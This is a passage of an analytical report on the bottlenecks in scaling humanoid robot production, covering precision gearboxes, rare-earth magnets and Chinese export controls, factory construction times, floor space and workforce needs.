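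Denain and Rivière doubt that hands will delay early growth. Warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full human dexterity, and Physical Intelligence, an American robot-software company, has done precise tasks with simple grippers. This seems right for the next few years, but it is less convincing for robots that assemble other robots, because simple grippers struggle with small screws and connectors.

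Other designs need fewer precision parts. In a direct-drive joint, which is still rare, a large motor turns the limb without a reducer. *Industry Overview*, a draft prospectus published by the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX), puts direct drive at about 2 billion yuan of a 110 billion yuan world market for robot actuators in 2025. It describes direct drive as best suited to quiet household machines such as robot vacuums.

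Humanoid makers more often compromise with "quasi-direct drive", which pairs a strong motor with a low-ratio gearbox, as in Unitree's G1. *2026人形机器人产业展望* (任, 郑 and 周, 2026) reports that PrimeBOT's backpack-sized Q1 uses joints of this type about the size of an egg. The gearbox in such a joint can be less precise because the controller can correct small errors.

Unitree's plans suggest that the planetary ceiling leaves out many of these simple gearboxes. The company has committed to capacity for 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year, I-Connect007 reports. Those robots would need about 3.1 million joints, at 23 per humanoid and 12 per quadruped. That is slightly more than the world's output of planetary reducers in Denain and Rivière's count. Unitree designs its own joints and gearboxes and can add production lines as it grows. A shortage of precision reducers would therefore hurt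 makers of strong, accurate factory robots much more than makers of small robots.

### Motors, encoders and torque sensors

Joint makers usually buy "frameless" motors, which come as two bare rings, one with copper coils and one with magnets, and build them into the joint. Leadshine, a Chinese motor company, delivered over 120,000 in 2025, more than 20 times as many as the year before, and is building automated lines for two million a year, according to Coinlive. At 25 motors per robot, two million would equip 80,000 humanoids. Apart from their rare-earth magnets, motors are unlikely to be the main limit on humanoid production, since many firms know how to wind them.

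Encoders and torque sensors are closer to running out, with enough of each for at most 1.25 million humanoids. An encoder reads a pattern of magnetic or optical marks on a turning ring. A robot with two per joint needs 40 or more. Torque sensors are easier to avoid, since joints with a low gear ratio can do without them. A joint with a strain wave gear often needs one because friction in the gearbox makes the load hard to measure at the motor.

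### The suppliers and their plans

| Supplier | Part | Recent output or capacity | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Drive Systems, Japan | Strain wave reducers | Capacity of 3.47 million in 2026 | More capacity in North America |
| Leaderdrive, China | Strain wave reducers | 433,700 made in 2025, capacity 640,000 | Another 1 million by the end of 2028 |
| Laifual, China | Strain wave reducers | 256,900 made in the first half of 2026 | 800,000 a year |
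| Schaeffler, Germany | Strain wave reducers | – | Volume production from 2027 |
| EYOU, China | Complete joints | 95,000 sold in 2025 | Over 1 million sold in 2026 |

Harmonic Drive Systems has expanded ahead of demand before. In 2021 it announced that it would raise capacity at its main Japanese plant from 150,000 to 220,000 reducers a month within a year (Harmonic Drive, *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant*, 2021). Humanoids have so far brought in less than it hoped. In November 2025 it expected 2.5 billion yen of humanoid orders for the year to March 2026 and said the amount could double or triple the following year (Investing.com, *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders*, 2025). Tripling would bring orders to 7.5 billion yen, still below an earlier sales target of 10 billion. The company began mass production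 for one North American startup in the six months to September 2025 (FilingReader, 2025).

Nabtesco, also Japanese, is the dominant maker of cycloidal reducers. EVSINT's *Industrial Robot Reducer Comparison* (2026) estimates that Nabtesco supplies reducers for about 60 percent of the world's industrial robots. The estimate comes from a robot seller, but if it is roughly right, Nabtesco's investment decisions could determine how many cycloidal reducers humanoid makers get.

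Leaderdrive is growing fast but still has idle machines. It used 43 percent of its capacity in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025. In July 2026 it postponed its million-reducer expansion from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, partly to fill its existing factory first. One humanoid maker, which had worked with Leaderdrive for over ten years, began mass production in 2025 and bought 40 million yuan of reducers, about 8 percent of Leaderdrive's sales of reducers and metal parts.

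Laifual is much busier. 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026) reports that the company ran at 95 percent of capacity in the first half of 2026 and more than doubled its shipments. Its average cost per reducer fell 27 percent in a year, from 482 yuan to 351 (about $50), partly because smaller reducers doubled their share of shipments to 10.6 percent.

EYOU's target is the hardest to believe. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the company expects to sell more than ten times as many joints in 2026 as in 2025. A million joints would equip about 40,000 humanoids at 25 each, which is well over half of the year's likely world total, even though Unitree makes its own joints. EYOU could reach its target only with large orders from makers of other kinds of robots or from humanoid makers stocking up for 2027.

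European companies have long made roller screws in small numbers for aircraft and machine tools, and some are now entering the humanoid market. The Swedish bearing maker SKF has formed a joint venture with Leaderdrive, which has begun volume production of its own roller screws, according to CFi.CN's *人形机器人需求爆发 绿的谐波产能扩张抢占万亿空间* (2026).

Robot makers can also become their suppliers' competitors. According to 虎嗅网, Leaderdrive supplied up to about 70 percent of the strain wave reducers for the upper limbs of Unitree's robots in 2025. Unitree is now developing more of its own joints, and Leaderdrive is responding by developing planetary reducers and complete joints with built-in force control. If robot makers take over joint production, suppliers' filings will become a less reliable measure of how many joints the world can make.

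### Waiting times and quality in 2026

Laifual had orders for more than 400,000 reducers at the end of July, about nine months of output at its first-half rate. Leaderdrive's order book at the end of 2025 was worth about five months of that year's sales. Harmonic Drive Systems' backlog grew 42 percent in the year to March 2026, according to Envalith. A new customer may therefore have to wait several months for a large order, but Leaderdrive's spare capacity suggests there is no general shortage yet.

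Frequent design changes are a problem for suppliers. By the end of 2025, Leaderdrive had written down its inventory by 22 percent, partly because new product versions and changed orders had left it with parts it might never use. It now plans to spend 100 million yuan on an assembly system that can switch between models and detect defects during assembly. This may be more useful than another large production line, because every robot maker wants a slightly different joint.

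The main doubt about Chinese reducers is their consistency. The headline of a June article in Securities Times, *人形机器人商业化提速 国产精密减速器需跨过一致性门槛* (2026), called consistency a threshold that Chinese reducers still had to cross. China has also revised its two national standards for strain wave reducers, the first major update in more than three decades, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). The revised standards take effect in April 2027. They won't show whether a reducer lasts three years in a robot's hip, but they should make suppliers easier to compare.

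Joints are also slow to put together. The head of Schaeffler's Chinese business told the August round table that a single joint still needed dozens of bolts. At 30 bolts per joint, a robot with 25 joints would need 750.

### How quickly the limit could move

Denain and Rivière think it is reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If humanoids suddenly became good enough for most manual work, they think output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million robots a year.

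A fourfold increase over the five years from 2025 requires growth of 32 percent a year, and a 10- to 30-fold increase requires 58 to 97 percent. Leaderdrive increased production by 72 percent in 2025, and Laifual's shipments grew by 112 percent in the year to mid-2026. These rates make the fourfold estimate look cautious, although both companies started small and Leaderdrive could grow by using machines it already owned. A fourfold increase would allow two million humanoids a year by Denain and Rivière's count, but only 1 to 1.6 million if strain wave output started at 2.9 to 4.7 million.

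The best argument for faster growth is that reducers don't require very advanced manufacturing. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres in chipmaking, and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers also accept low margins, and they are close to their customers, so they can test and change a design quickly.

New manufacturing methods could help even more. Schaeffler plans to press its strain wave gears into shape instead of cutting them, which would shorten some steps from minutes to seconds, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). The company expects to save more than 25 percent of the cost and 75 percent of the material. It has supplied over two million pressed strain wave gears to the car industry in ten years, so the method works at scale, although a robot's wrist may need more precision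 than a car part. Harmonic Drive Systems agreed in September to develop a resin strain wave gear with the Japanese parts maker NPR-Riken, according to Daiwa Investor Relations.

Production of roller screws will probably take longer to expand than production of reducers. A supplier that orders an imported thread grinder in December 2026 may not receive it until late 2027 or 2028, and would then have to learn to make good screws with it. The delay would first affect Tesla and other makers that rely on linear joints. They could switch to ball screws or rotary joints, but that would mean redesigning the legs.

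## Rare-earth magnets

Humanoid output would have to reach tens of millions a year before it strained the world's supply of rare-earth magnets. Denain and Rivière estimate that precision gearboxes would run short at about 500,000 humanoids a year, and they don't list magnets among the limiting parts. But nearly all the magnets come from China, whose government can delay even a foreign robot maker that needs only a few tonnes.

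### Why joint motors use them

Stronger magnets on the rotor let a smaller motor produce the same torque, which matters most in a wrist or a forearm. Neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets are among the strongest permanent magnets, which keep their field without electricity. Most of their rare-earth content is neodymium and praseodymium, two similar metals that the industry usually sells together as "NdPr".

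A joint motor warms up when it holds a load, and heat makes its NdFeB magnets less able to resist the opposing field of the coils. If a magnet gets too hot, it permanently loses some of its magnetism. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two "heavy" rare earths, raise the magnet's resistance to opposing fields, called coercivity. The best magnets can withstand 230°C, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Rare earth elements*. Makers add as little dysprosium and terbium as they can because these elements are expensive and take the place of some NdPr, which makes the magnet slightly weaker.

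Robot makers don't publish which grades of magnet they buy. In *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, Alden assumes an even mix of two middle grades, rated for 120°C and 150°C. The US Department of Energy's recipes for these grades contain 28 and 42 grams of dysprosium per kilogram, respectively. Manufacturers can halve those amounts with grain boundary diffusion, in which dysprosium soaks in along the boundaries between the magnet's grains. A kilogram of the mix would then contain about 17.5 grams of dysprosium and 280 grams of NdPr. If robots need magnets one grade higher or lower, the dysprosium figure changes by up to half.

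### From mine to magnet

Rare earths come from two kinds of deposit. At hard-rock mines such as Mountain Pass in California, workers crush and mill the ore and concentrate the useful minerals, which contain mostly light rare earths such as neodymium. Much of the world's dysprosium and terbium comes from soft clays in southern China and Myanmar, where miners wash the metals out with a chemical solution.

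Either way, a plant purifies the material into a mixed compound of many rare earths. Separating them is the hardest chemical step, because the elements behave almost identically. Refiners pass the mixture through long chains of tanks in which the elements divide unevenly between two liquids, and each stage separates them a little more. The products are pure oxides.

Another plant dissolves the oxides in molten salt and uses electricity to turn them into metal. Alloy makers melt the metal with iron and boron, cast it into thin flakes and mill the flakes to powder. Magnet makers line up the grains in a magnetic field, press them into blocks and sinter the blocks, heating them until the powder fuses. They then cut the blocks to shape, coat the pieces against corrosion and magnetise them.

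The mining, refining and magnet shares below come from the IEA. The 2025 refining figure is from a later IEA study, reported by Enlit World. The dysprosium and terbium figure comes from Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook to 2040* (2026). The table's metal and alloy figure is an older estimate from Fastmarkets' *Rare earth magnet market for EVs could be worth $5bn*.

| Step | China's share of world output |
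|---|---|
| Mining of magnet rare earths | 60% in 2024 |
| Refining of magnet rare earths | 91% in 2024, 85% in 2025 |
| Refining of dysprosium and terbium only | Over 99% in recent years |
| Metal and alloy | 80–90% |
| Sintered magnets | 94% in 2024 |

In 2005, China made only about half of the world's sintered magnets, and Japan made most of the rest. Japan's share has since fallen to about 5 percent. The recent drop in China's refining share came from new American projects and higher output in Malaysia.

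Mining is the least concentrated step. For all rare earths combined, China mined 270,000 tonnes of oxide in 2025, compared with 51,000 in the United States and 29,000 in Australia, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But a new mine outside China doesn't make a robot maker independent of China if the ore has to be refined there. Myanmar mined over 40 percent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024 and has long sent its material to China for refining.

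### How much one robot needs

Published estimates run from 2 to 4.5 kg of magnets per humanoid. *2025 NdFeB Market* (2025), from the Chinese metals-data firm SMM, gives 2 to 4 kg for Tesla's Optimus, and Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives the same range for a typical humanoid. Both mention "more than 40" servo motors, so they are probably repeating one estimate. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March* forecasts about 4 kg for an advanced robot. Livewire Markets' *Rise of the machines* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of 0.9 kg of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) metal, which corresponds to about 3.2 kg of magnets at 280 grams of NdPr per kilogram of magnet.

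Alden attributes most of the variation in magnet mass to gearing. Robots with strain wave gears and small motors use about 2 kg of magnets, while those with low-ratio gearboxes and large motors, the usual Chinese design, use about 4.5 kg.

The robot's size also matters. Unitree's G1 has low-ratio gearboxes but weighs only 35 kg. If it held 4.5 kg of magnets, they would make up 13 percent of its weight and average nearly 200 grams for each of its 23 motors, which seems too much for joints that small. The published figures probably describe adult-sized machines and overstate the magnet content of the average humanoid sold in 2026.

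The weight of magnets in each robot could rise as robots gain joints. Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* puts the average humanoid at 30 to 40 degrees of freedom and the new Atlas at 56. Adamas expects designs to approach 78, its count of human joints. Interchangeable tools with their own motors would add more. But many of the extra joints will be in the hands, which account for only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so doubling the number of joints shouldn't double the weight of magnets. The calculations below use 3 kg per robot.

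### One million, ten million and a hundred million robots

If each humanoid contains 3 kg of magnets, the 54,000 to 64,000 that Counterpoint's figures suggest for 2026 would contain 160 to 190 tonnes. A million would need 3,000 tonnes.

World output is harder to estimate. SMM counts about 330,000 tonnes of Chinese NdFeB in 2025, which implies about 350,000 tonnes worldwide if China makes 94 percent of the total. These figures are for uncut blanks, and part of every blank becomes scrap. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that ten billion robots would use 186 times a year's world production. At 4 kg per robot, that implies a yearly output of about 215,000 tonnes, which is probably closer to the weight of finished magnets.

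The last two columns of the table compare the amounts the robots need with the amounts sold in 2024, which Alden puts at 87,000 tonnes of NdPr and 4,700 tonnes of heavy rare earths. The heavy rare-earth figure counts each tonne of terbium as 2.5 tonnes of dysprosium because terbium is 2.5 times as effective.

| Humanoids a year | Magnets | Share of magnet output | Share of NdPr | Share of dysprosium and terbium |
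|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,000 tonnes | 0.9–1.4% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 million | 30,000 tonnes | 9–14% | 10% | 11% |
| 100 million | 300,000 tonnes | 86–140% | 97% | 112% |

Alden estimates that the 21 million electric cars sold in 2025 contained 30,100 tonnes of magnets, almost exactly what ten million robots would need. SMM's *NdFeB Production May Increase Slightly in 2025* gives a much higher figure of 57,000 tonnes for China's electric cars alone in 2024, and projects 75,000 for 2025. That is over 4 kg per car, compared with Alden's 1.4 kg. SMM may be including magnet blanks and the magnets in each car's many small motors. Ten million robots would need 40 percent of the amount SMM projected for China's electric cars in 2025.

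Humanoids' demand for heavy rare earths is even smaller compared with that of electric cars, because car motors run hotter and their magnets contain about 2.8 times as much dysprosium per kilogram. Alden finds that matching the heavy rare earths in today's electric cars would take 26 million humanoids a year. New wind turbines in China used 9,735 tonnes of magnets in 2024, according to SMM, enough for 3.2 million robots.

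At about 3 kg of magnets per robot, IDC's forecast of 750,000 humanoids in 2030 would require about 2,250 tonnes, or roughly 1% of the world's current output of finished magnets. Denain and Rivière consider five to ten million a year plausible by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly become very useful, which would require 15,000 to 30,000 tonnes. They also extend the recent trend to 2031 and get 75 million, though they regard the humanoid part of that extrapolation as highly speculative. Those robots would require 225,000 tonnes, roughly all the finished magnets the world makes now.

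Magnet-pressing capacity would be a minor obstacle to robot production. Chinese plants made 28,700 tonnes of magnet blanks in December 2025 while running at 67 percent of capacity, according to SMM. Their unused capacity could make another 167,000 tonnes a year. Even if 40 percent of that became scrap, the rest would be enough for about 33 million robots a year.

Getting the rare earths for those factories would be harder. Neodymium is mined together with cerium and lanthanum, which make up almost half of the market by volume but are worth very little. A mine that doubles its neodymium output also has to sell or store twice as much of the other rare earths. The IEA calls this the "basket problem", and it makes supply slow to respond to the price of any one element.

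Demand for magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, and the market stayed well supplied until the trade disputes of 2025, even as electric-car sales rose from 300,000 in 2014 to over 17 million in 2024. Ten million robots a year look manageable if production takes a decade to reach that level, but growth would be much more disruptive if it took three years.

### Chinese export controls

China has restricted rare-earth exports before. Its 2010 quotas raised some prices as much as tenfold, and it removed the quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

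China's current rules date from 4 April 2025, when it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports dropped sharply in April and May. Several carmakers slowed or stopped production lines because they couldn't get magnets.

On Tesla's earnings call on 22 April, Elon Musk said the rules had affected Optimus. He said Tesla could build motors without permanent magnets but had chosen magnets for the robot's arms, where space is tight. China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go into weapons. Tesla hoped to build 5,000 robots that year. At 3 kg of magnets per robot, they would have needed 15 tonnes, compared with the 57,000 tonnes China exported in 2025.

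Magnets probably weren't the main reason Tesla missed that target, because by August 2026 it was building several hundred robots a week under the same licensing rules. Tesla must have obtained licences or found magnets that didn't need them.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five elements, including holmium, which magnet makers had begun to substitute for elements already on the list. They also covered processing equipment. From December they would have applied to goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of the contents, so a robot assembled in Texas and sold in Germany could have needed China's permission.

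China suspended the October rules for a year in November 2025, after presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the Ministry of Commerce extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Exporters still need a licence for each sale of dysprosium or terbium (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), because the truce never covered the April 2025 rules. Refined NdPr needs no licence, which gives foreign companies a reason to use magnets without heavy rare earths.

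Foreign robot makers have also been able to avoid the licences by buying complete Chinese joints with the magnets inside, because the April list covers magnets and materials but not finished parts. But from 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for robot joints too.

### A world shortage and an export ban

A worldwide shortage would affect every robot maker, including the Chinese ones. Such a shortage becomes a serious possibility somewhere above ten million humanoids a year, at which point robots would use more than a tenth of the world's magnet materials. At 100 million a year, robots would need about as much as all of today's users combined.

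An export ban could stop a foreign company at any volume, even one as small as Tesla's 15 tonnes. Refineries outside China produce about 7,800 tonnes of NdPr a year, which Alden calculates would supply 8.7 million robots if no other industry bought any. Heavy rare earths are the tighter limit. If China refines over 99 percent of the dysprosium and terbium, the rest of the world produces under 47 tonnes a year, measured as dysprosium. That would be enough for fewer than 900,000 robots, with nothing left for cars or weapons.

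At today's volumes a stockpile would be good protection. A company that makes 10,000 robots a year needs 30 tonnes of magnets, which two shipping containers could carry. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. A stockpile gives a company time to find another supplier, but it is of little use to one planning to make a million robots every year.

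A ban would also have little effect on the number of robots in the world for now, because Chinese companies make about 95 percent of humanoids and don't need export licences to buy magnets at home. The ban would move more of the industry to China.

The price of rare earths matters much less than access to them. The IEA found in 2026 that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. But a robot contains only about 50 grams of them, along with 0.85 kg of NdPr. The NdPr costs about $94 at $110 a kilogram, the minimum price that the US government guarantees one American producer. Tripling that price would add roughly half a percent to the cost of a robot with $35,000 of parts.

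### Magnet plants outside China

MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, is the producer with the guaranteed price. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of its shares and to support its NdPr price for ten years. MP made its first magnets at a plant in Texas in the last quarter of 2025 and plans to reach 10,000 tonnes a year, according to SMM's *US MP Materials' 2025 Pr-Nd Production Doubles* (2026). Most of that will come from a second Texas plant, in Northlake, where construction started in 2026. Pitts puts the Northlake plant's target at 7,000 tonnes.

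Ten thousand tonnes of magnets would equip 3.3 million robots, though General Motors and the armed forces also want them. MP seems to have enough light rare earths. It produced 917 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the first quarter of 2026, enough for about 11,000 tonnes of magnets a year at that rate. It is more likely to run short of the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium. In May, MP's managers described heavy rare-earth separation at Mountain Pass as "imminent", but mines rich in light rare earths contain only traces of heavy ones.

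Two other American companies with government backing, Vulcan Elements and USA Rare Earth, are also each aiming for 10,000 tonnes. In Europe, Neo Performance Materials planned to have 2,000 tonnes of capacity in Estonia by the end of 2026. As of January 2026, Adamas Intelligence counted nearly 80,000 tonnes of yearly capacity outside China that was either operating or planned for 2030.

The IEA's figure of 18,000 tonnes by 2035 counts only the rare-earth content. At 30 percent rare earths, that is about 60,000 tonnes of magnets, which is not far from the other figure. Either amount would be enough for at least 20 million robots if robots got all the magnets, but they won't, because the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* forecasts that demand outside China will grow 50 percent by 2035. Existing plants, with their planned expansions, would meet well under 20 percent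 of that demand.

Many of the announced plants may also open late or run below capacity, as robot factories have. Only one company outside China sells equipment for grain boundary diffusion, and its equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese version. A new plant that can't afford it would have to put more dysprosium, its scarcest material, in each magnet.

New mines will help with the ore. Lynas, the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China, made about 12,000 tonnes of oxides in 2025 and should reach 16,000 in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Another Australian company, Iluka, expects to start production in 2027. Serra Verde in Brazil may be the most important mine for heavy elements, as the only significant source outside Asia. It aims to extract 6,400 tonnes of mixed oxides a year by the end of 2027, though somebody outside China will still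 have to separate them.

Recycling robots can't add much to the supply of rare earths soon, because so few have been built. Most recycled rare earths now come from factory scrap, and most of that scrap is in China, where plants could recover over 80,000 tonnes of oxide a year in 2024, according to Argus Media's *China’s recycled rare earth output falls in 2024*. Other countries will have more to recycle from old car motors and wind turbines. The IEA thinks recycling could cut the need for newly mined material by up to 35 percent by 2050.

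### Motors with fewer rare earths

Robot makers could switch some joints to ferrite magnets, a cheap ceramic type made mostly of iron oxide. Alden estimates that a ferrite motor must be about 30 percent heavier to give the same torque. If a full-size robot carried 15 kg of motors, that would add 4.5 kg, and the legs would need still more torque to carry the extra weight. The estimate may be optimistic, because a ferrite magnet's field is about a third as strong as a rare-earth magnet's and the motor has to be redesigned to make up the difference. Ferrite motors are also too bulky for most fingers, but hip and shoulder joints have more room and contain most of the magnets.

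Motors without permanent magnets suit cars better than robots. They need current to create a magnetic field even when nothing moves, so a robot standing still holding a box would drain its battery and heat its joints. But if half of electric cars switched to such motors, the 15,000 tonnes of magnets saved would supply five million robots.

Japan made a similar shift after the 2010 quotas. Its government and manufacturers worked together to reduce their use of rare earths, and the country's demand fell to 30 percent below its 2010 level.

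A higher gear ratio needs no new kind of motor. Alden argues that Western makers already use higher gear ratios to save on magnets, while Chinese makers, who can buy magnets cheaply, save on gearboxes instead. He and a colleague, Amelia Michael, don't consider precision gearboxes a bottleneck for Western robots. That is probably right at today's volumes, but it looks doubtful at a million robots a year, because the extra gearboxes would mostly be strain wave reducers, and the world may only make enough of those for 240,000 to 390,000 humanoids.

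## How quickly factories can be built and staffed

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new humanoid factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Those times roughly cover the period until the first robots come off the line, and full output can come much later.

### From copper wire to a robot that walks

1X, Figure and UBTECH have all described their production lines. The details differ, but the work happens in much the same order.

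Production of 1X's NEO robot in Hayward, California, starts with the joints. Machines wind copper wire into coils and press the finished stator, the fixed part of the motor, into its housing, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). The plant also makes the braided cords that the motors pull to move NEO's limbs. Hands and batteries have separate production lines. The machine that builds the battery packs can complete a weld every half second.

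Workers then join the motors and frame parts into arms, legs and a torso. At 1X, each station receives a kit of parts for its step, and the factory's software records the torque applied to the fasteners. Power and data cables have to run from the torso to every joint, with enough slack to bend but not so much that they snag. 1X switches the robot on in stages during assembly, so a bad connection shows up at the station where it was made.

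The maker must calibrate each joint by recording the encoder's reading when the joint is straight, because later readings are useless without that reference. An error of half a degree at the hip would put an adult-sized robot's foot about 7 mm out of place. At 1X, the robot first stands up before it gets its covers, while technicians can still reach the inside.

Testing each robot takes hours. Figure puts each one through more than 80 functional tests and a "burn-in", in which it squats, jogs and does shoulder presses for thousands of cycles so that weak parts fail in the factory. UBTECH tests each finished robot for more than four hours and inspects its surface in a tunnel of lights, according to 曹 (2026), in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*. At UBTECH's planned rate of one robot every ten minutes, about 24 robots would be in testing at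 once.

Just over 80 percent of Figure's robots pass end-of-line testing on the first try, compared with 99.3 percent of its battery packs. The lower rate for whole robots isn't surprising, because a robot with a 99.7 percent chance of passing each of 80 tests has only about a 79 percent chance of passing all of them.

### Which steps are automated

Makers have mostly automated small, repetitive jobs. According to Figure's *BotQ*, the company uses a machine to grease gearboxes because it controls the amount and position of the grease better than a person with a grease gun. It uses a robot to pick up, scan and test every battery cell because the robot is much faster than a person. 1X has also automated some of its soldering.

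Redesigning the parts can save more time than automating the assembly. Computer-controlled machines cut many of the parts for Figure's previous robot from solid metal, and some parts took more than a week. Steel moulds now make equivalent parts in under 20 seconds. The moulds are expensive, so they only save money at high volume, and any later design change may require a new mould.

Humanoids have started to help in factories, mainly by moving things. At UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, which opened on 12 September 2026, the company's Cruzr robots stack and unstack pallets and load and carry goods, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Final assembly uses robotic arms, lifting aids and rotating workbenches alongside human workers. 1X's robots are learning to stock parts for the technicians.

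In March 2025, Figure said its humanoids would help build other humanoids that year by carrying materials and assembling key components. When it later described raising production to one robot an hour, it did not mention humanoids working on the production line. The uses it listed for the robots were research, data collection, housework trials and commercial development.

### Building a plant or converting one

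The estimate of six to nine months for a new factory in China assumes that cost is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual there. Denain and Rivière rely partly on Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In the United States, converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months, much less than building on an empty site. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric cars in eight to ten months. Conversion saves little time in China because new plants are built so quickly there.

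Tesla's Fremont factory is the first real test of how quickly a factory can be converted to build humanoids. The last Model S and X left the line in early May 2026. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that less than six months later, Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of a line planned to make one million robots a year and had started early production. That is slightly faster than the estimate for a conversion, although the line wasn't quite complete.

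However, Elon Musk expects to need another year, "maybe longer", to reach the full rate, which would be at least 17 months after the last car was built. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and output depends on whichever is in shortest supply (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Conversion times are therefore a decent guide to when a plant will produce its first robots, but a poor one to when it will reach full output.

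Small plants can start sooner. 1X set up its 58,000-square-foot Hayward factory in three months, presumably in an existing building, and had made 17,000 motors there by the end of April 2026. Each hand of its NEO robot has 22 degrees of freedom. If each degree of freedom needs its own motor, 17,000 motors would be enough for just the hands of fewer than 390 robots.

Figure raised its production rate from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. It calls this a 24-fold improvement, but daily output rises that much only if the line runs around the clock. At that pace, Figure would have built the roughly 350 robots it had delivered in about 15 days, so it can't have kept up the new rate for long.

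PrimeBOT increased output fastest, without building a factory. The company, which AgiBot controls through Swancor, had the electronics manufacturer Lens Technology make its small companion robots under contract, according to Yicai Global's *China's Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026). Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that daily assembly capacity rose from 10 to 240 robots in 37 days. The second 5,000 robots took a fortnight to make, or about 360 a day. At that rate, output would reach 130,000 robots a year, twice the annualized rate of global humanoid shipments in the third quarter.

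A contract manufacturer with idle space and trained staff can evidently skip most of the construction delay. PrimeBOT's robots are also small, which probably helps. A 70 kg factory robot needs stronger joints, heavier lifting equipment and longer tests, so fewer electronics firms could start building one at short notice.

### Floor space for ten million robots a year

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on Agility's RoboFab, which has 70,000 square feet. They assume that its target of 10,000 robots a year is somewhat optimistic and use 60 percent of it:

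10,000 × 0.6 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year

At that density, building ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

By their own estimate, RoboFab makes far fewer than 6,000 robots a year. The table shows how much the answer depends on the number used.

| Plant | Robots a year | Robots per square foot | Space for 10 million a year |
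|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFab, estimated output | 150–500 | 0.002–0.007 | 1.4–4.7 billion square feet |
| RoboFab, 60% of target | 6,000 | 0.09 | About 110 million |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou, planned | 10,000 | 0.07 | About 150 million |
| 1X, Hayward, planned | 10,000 | 0.17 | About 60 million |

The first row greatly understates what a busy factory could produce, since RoboFab has probably lacked orders rather than space. But the other three rows are based on plans. 1X has also been inconsistent about whether its figure of 10,000 includes a second site. If it does, 1X's density would be lower.

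Output also depends on how many shifts a factory runs. At one robot every ten minutes, UBTECH could make 10,000 in about 1,670 hours, or a little over 200 eight-hour days. A second shift would double its output from the same building.

Car plants are better evidence than RoboFab because they are already running. They make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, and Denain and Rivière found a similar density for a factory that makes quadruped robots. A full production line for humanoids should be able to match that, since a humanoid is much smaller than a car and doesn't need a large paint shop. I would trust 0.09 robots per square foot per year as a rough figure mainly because of this comparison. That figure covers only the robot factories, and the plants that make gearboxes and motors would need additional space.

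### Workers

Building one Tesla-sized plant takes about 2,000 people, so building 20 at once would take about 40,000. Denain and Rivière estimate that running them would take 40,000 workers if the plants resemble battery factories, or 80,000 to 120,000 if they resemble car factories.

These staffing figures look low. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, 120,000 workers could spend 24 hours on each of ten million robots, and 40,000 could spend only eight. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, or 100 hours of work per robot even at its full production target. Scaled up by floor space, its plan implies nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière mention that RoboFab's staffing is above the range for car plants and expect larger factories to be more efficient, but the implied workforce is more than six times the higher figure of 120,000.

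Other companies' figures also suggest a need for more workers. 1X had just over 200 employees at Hayward for a planned 10,000 robots a year, or about 40 hours of work per robot. Direct labour made up 8.1 percent of Unitree's production costs in 2025, or about 5,000 yuan for an average humanoid. At an assumed 40 yuan an hour, that pays for 125 hours, including the time Unitree spends making its own joints.

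If each robot takes 100 hours of labor, building ten million a year would require 500,000 workers. That is somewhat more than Toyota employs, which is a lot of hiring but not impossible for a country like China. Most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, and companies could train people while they build the factories. Engineers who can design a production line and fix its faults may be harder to find. Tesla had to move some engineers from its car lines, and Figure recruited people who had spent their careers on this work.

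### Wartime production

Denain and Rivière also look at how quickly industries grew when a war suddenly raised demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
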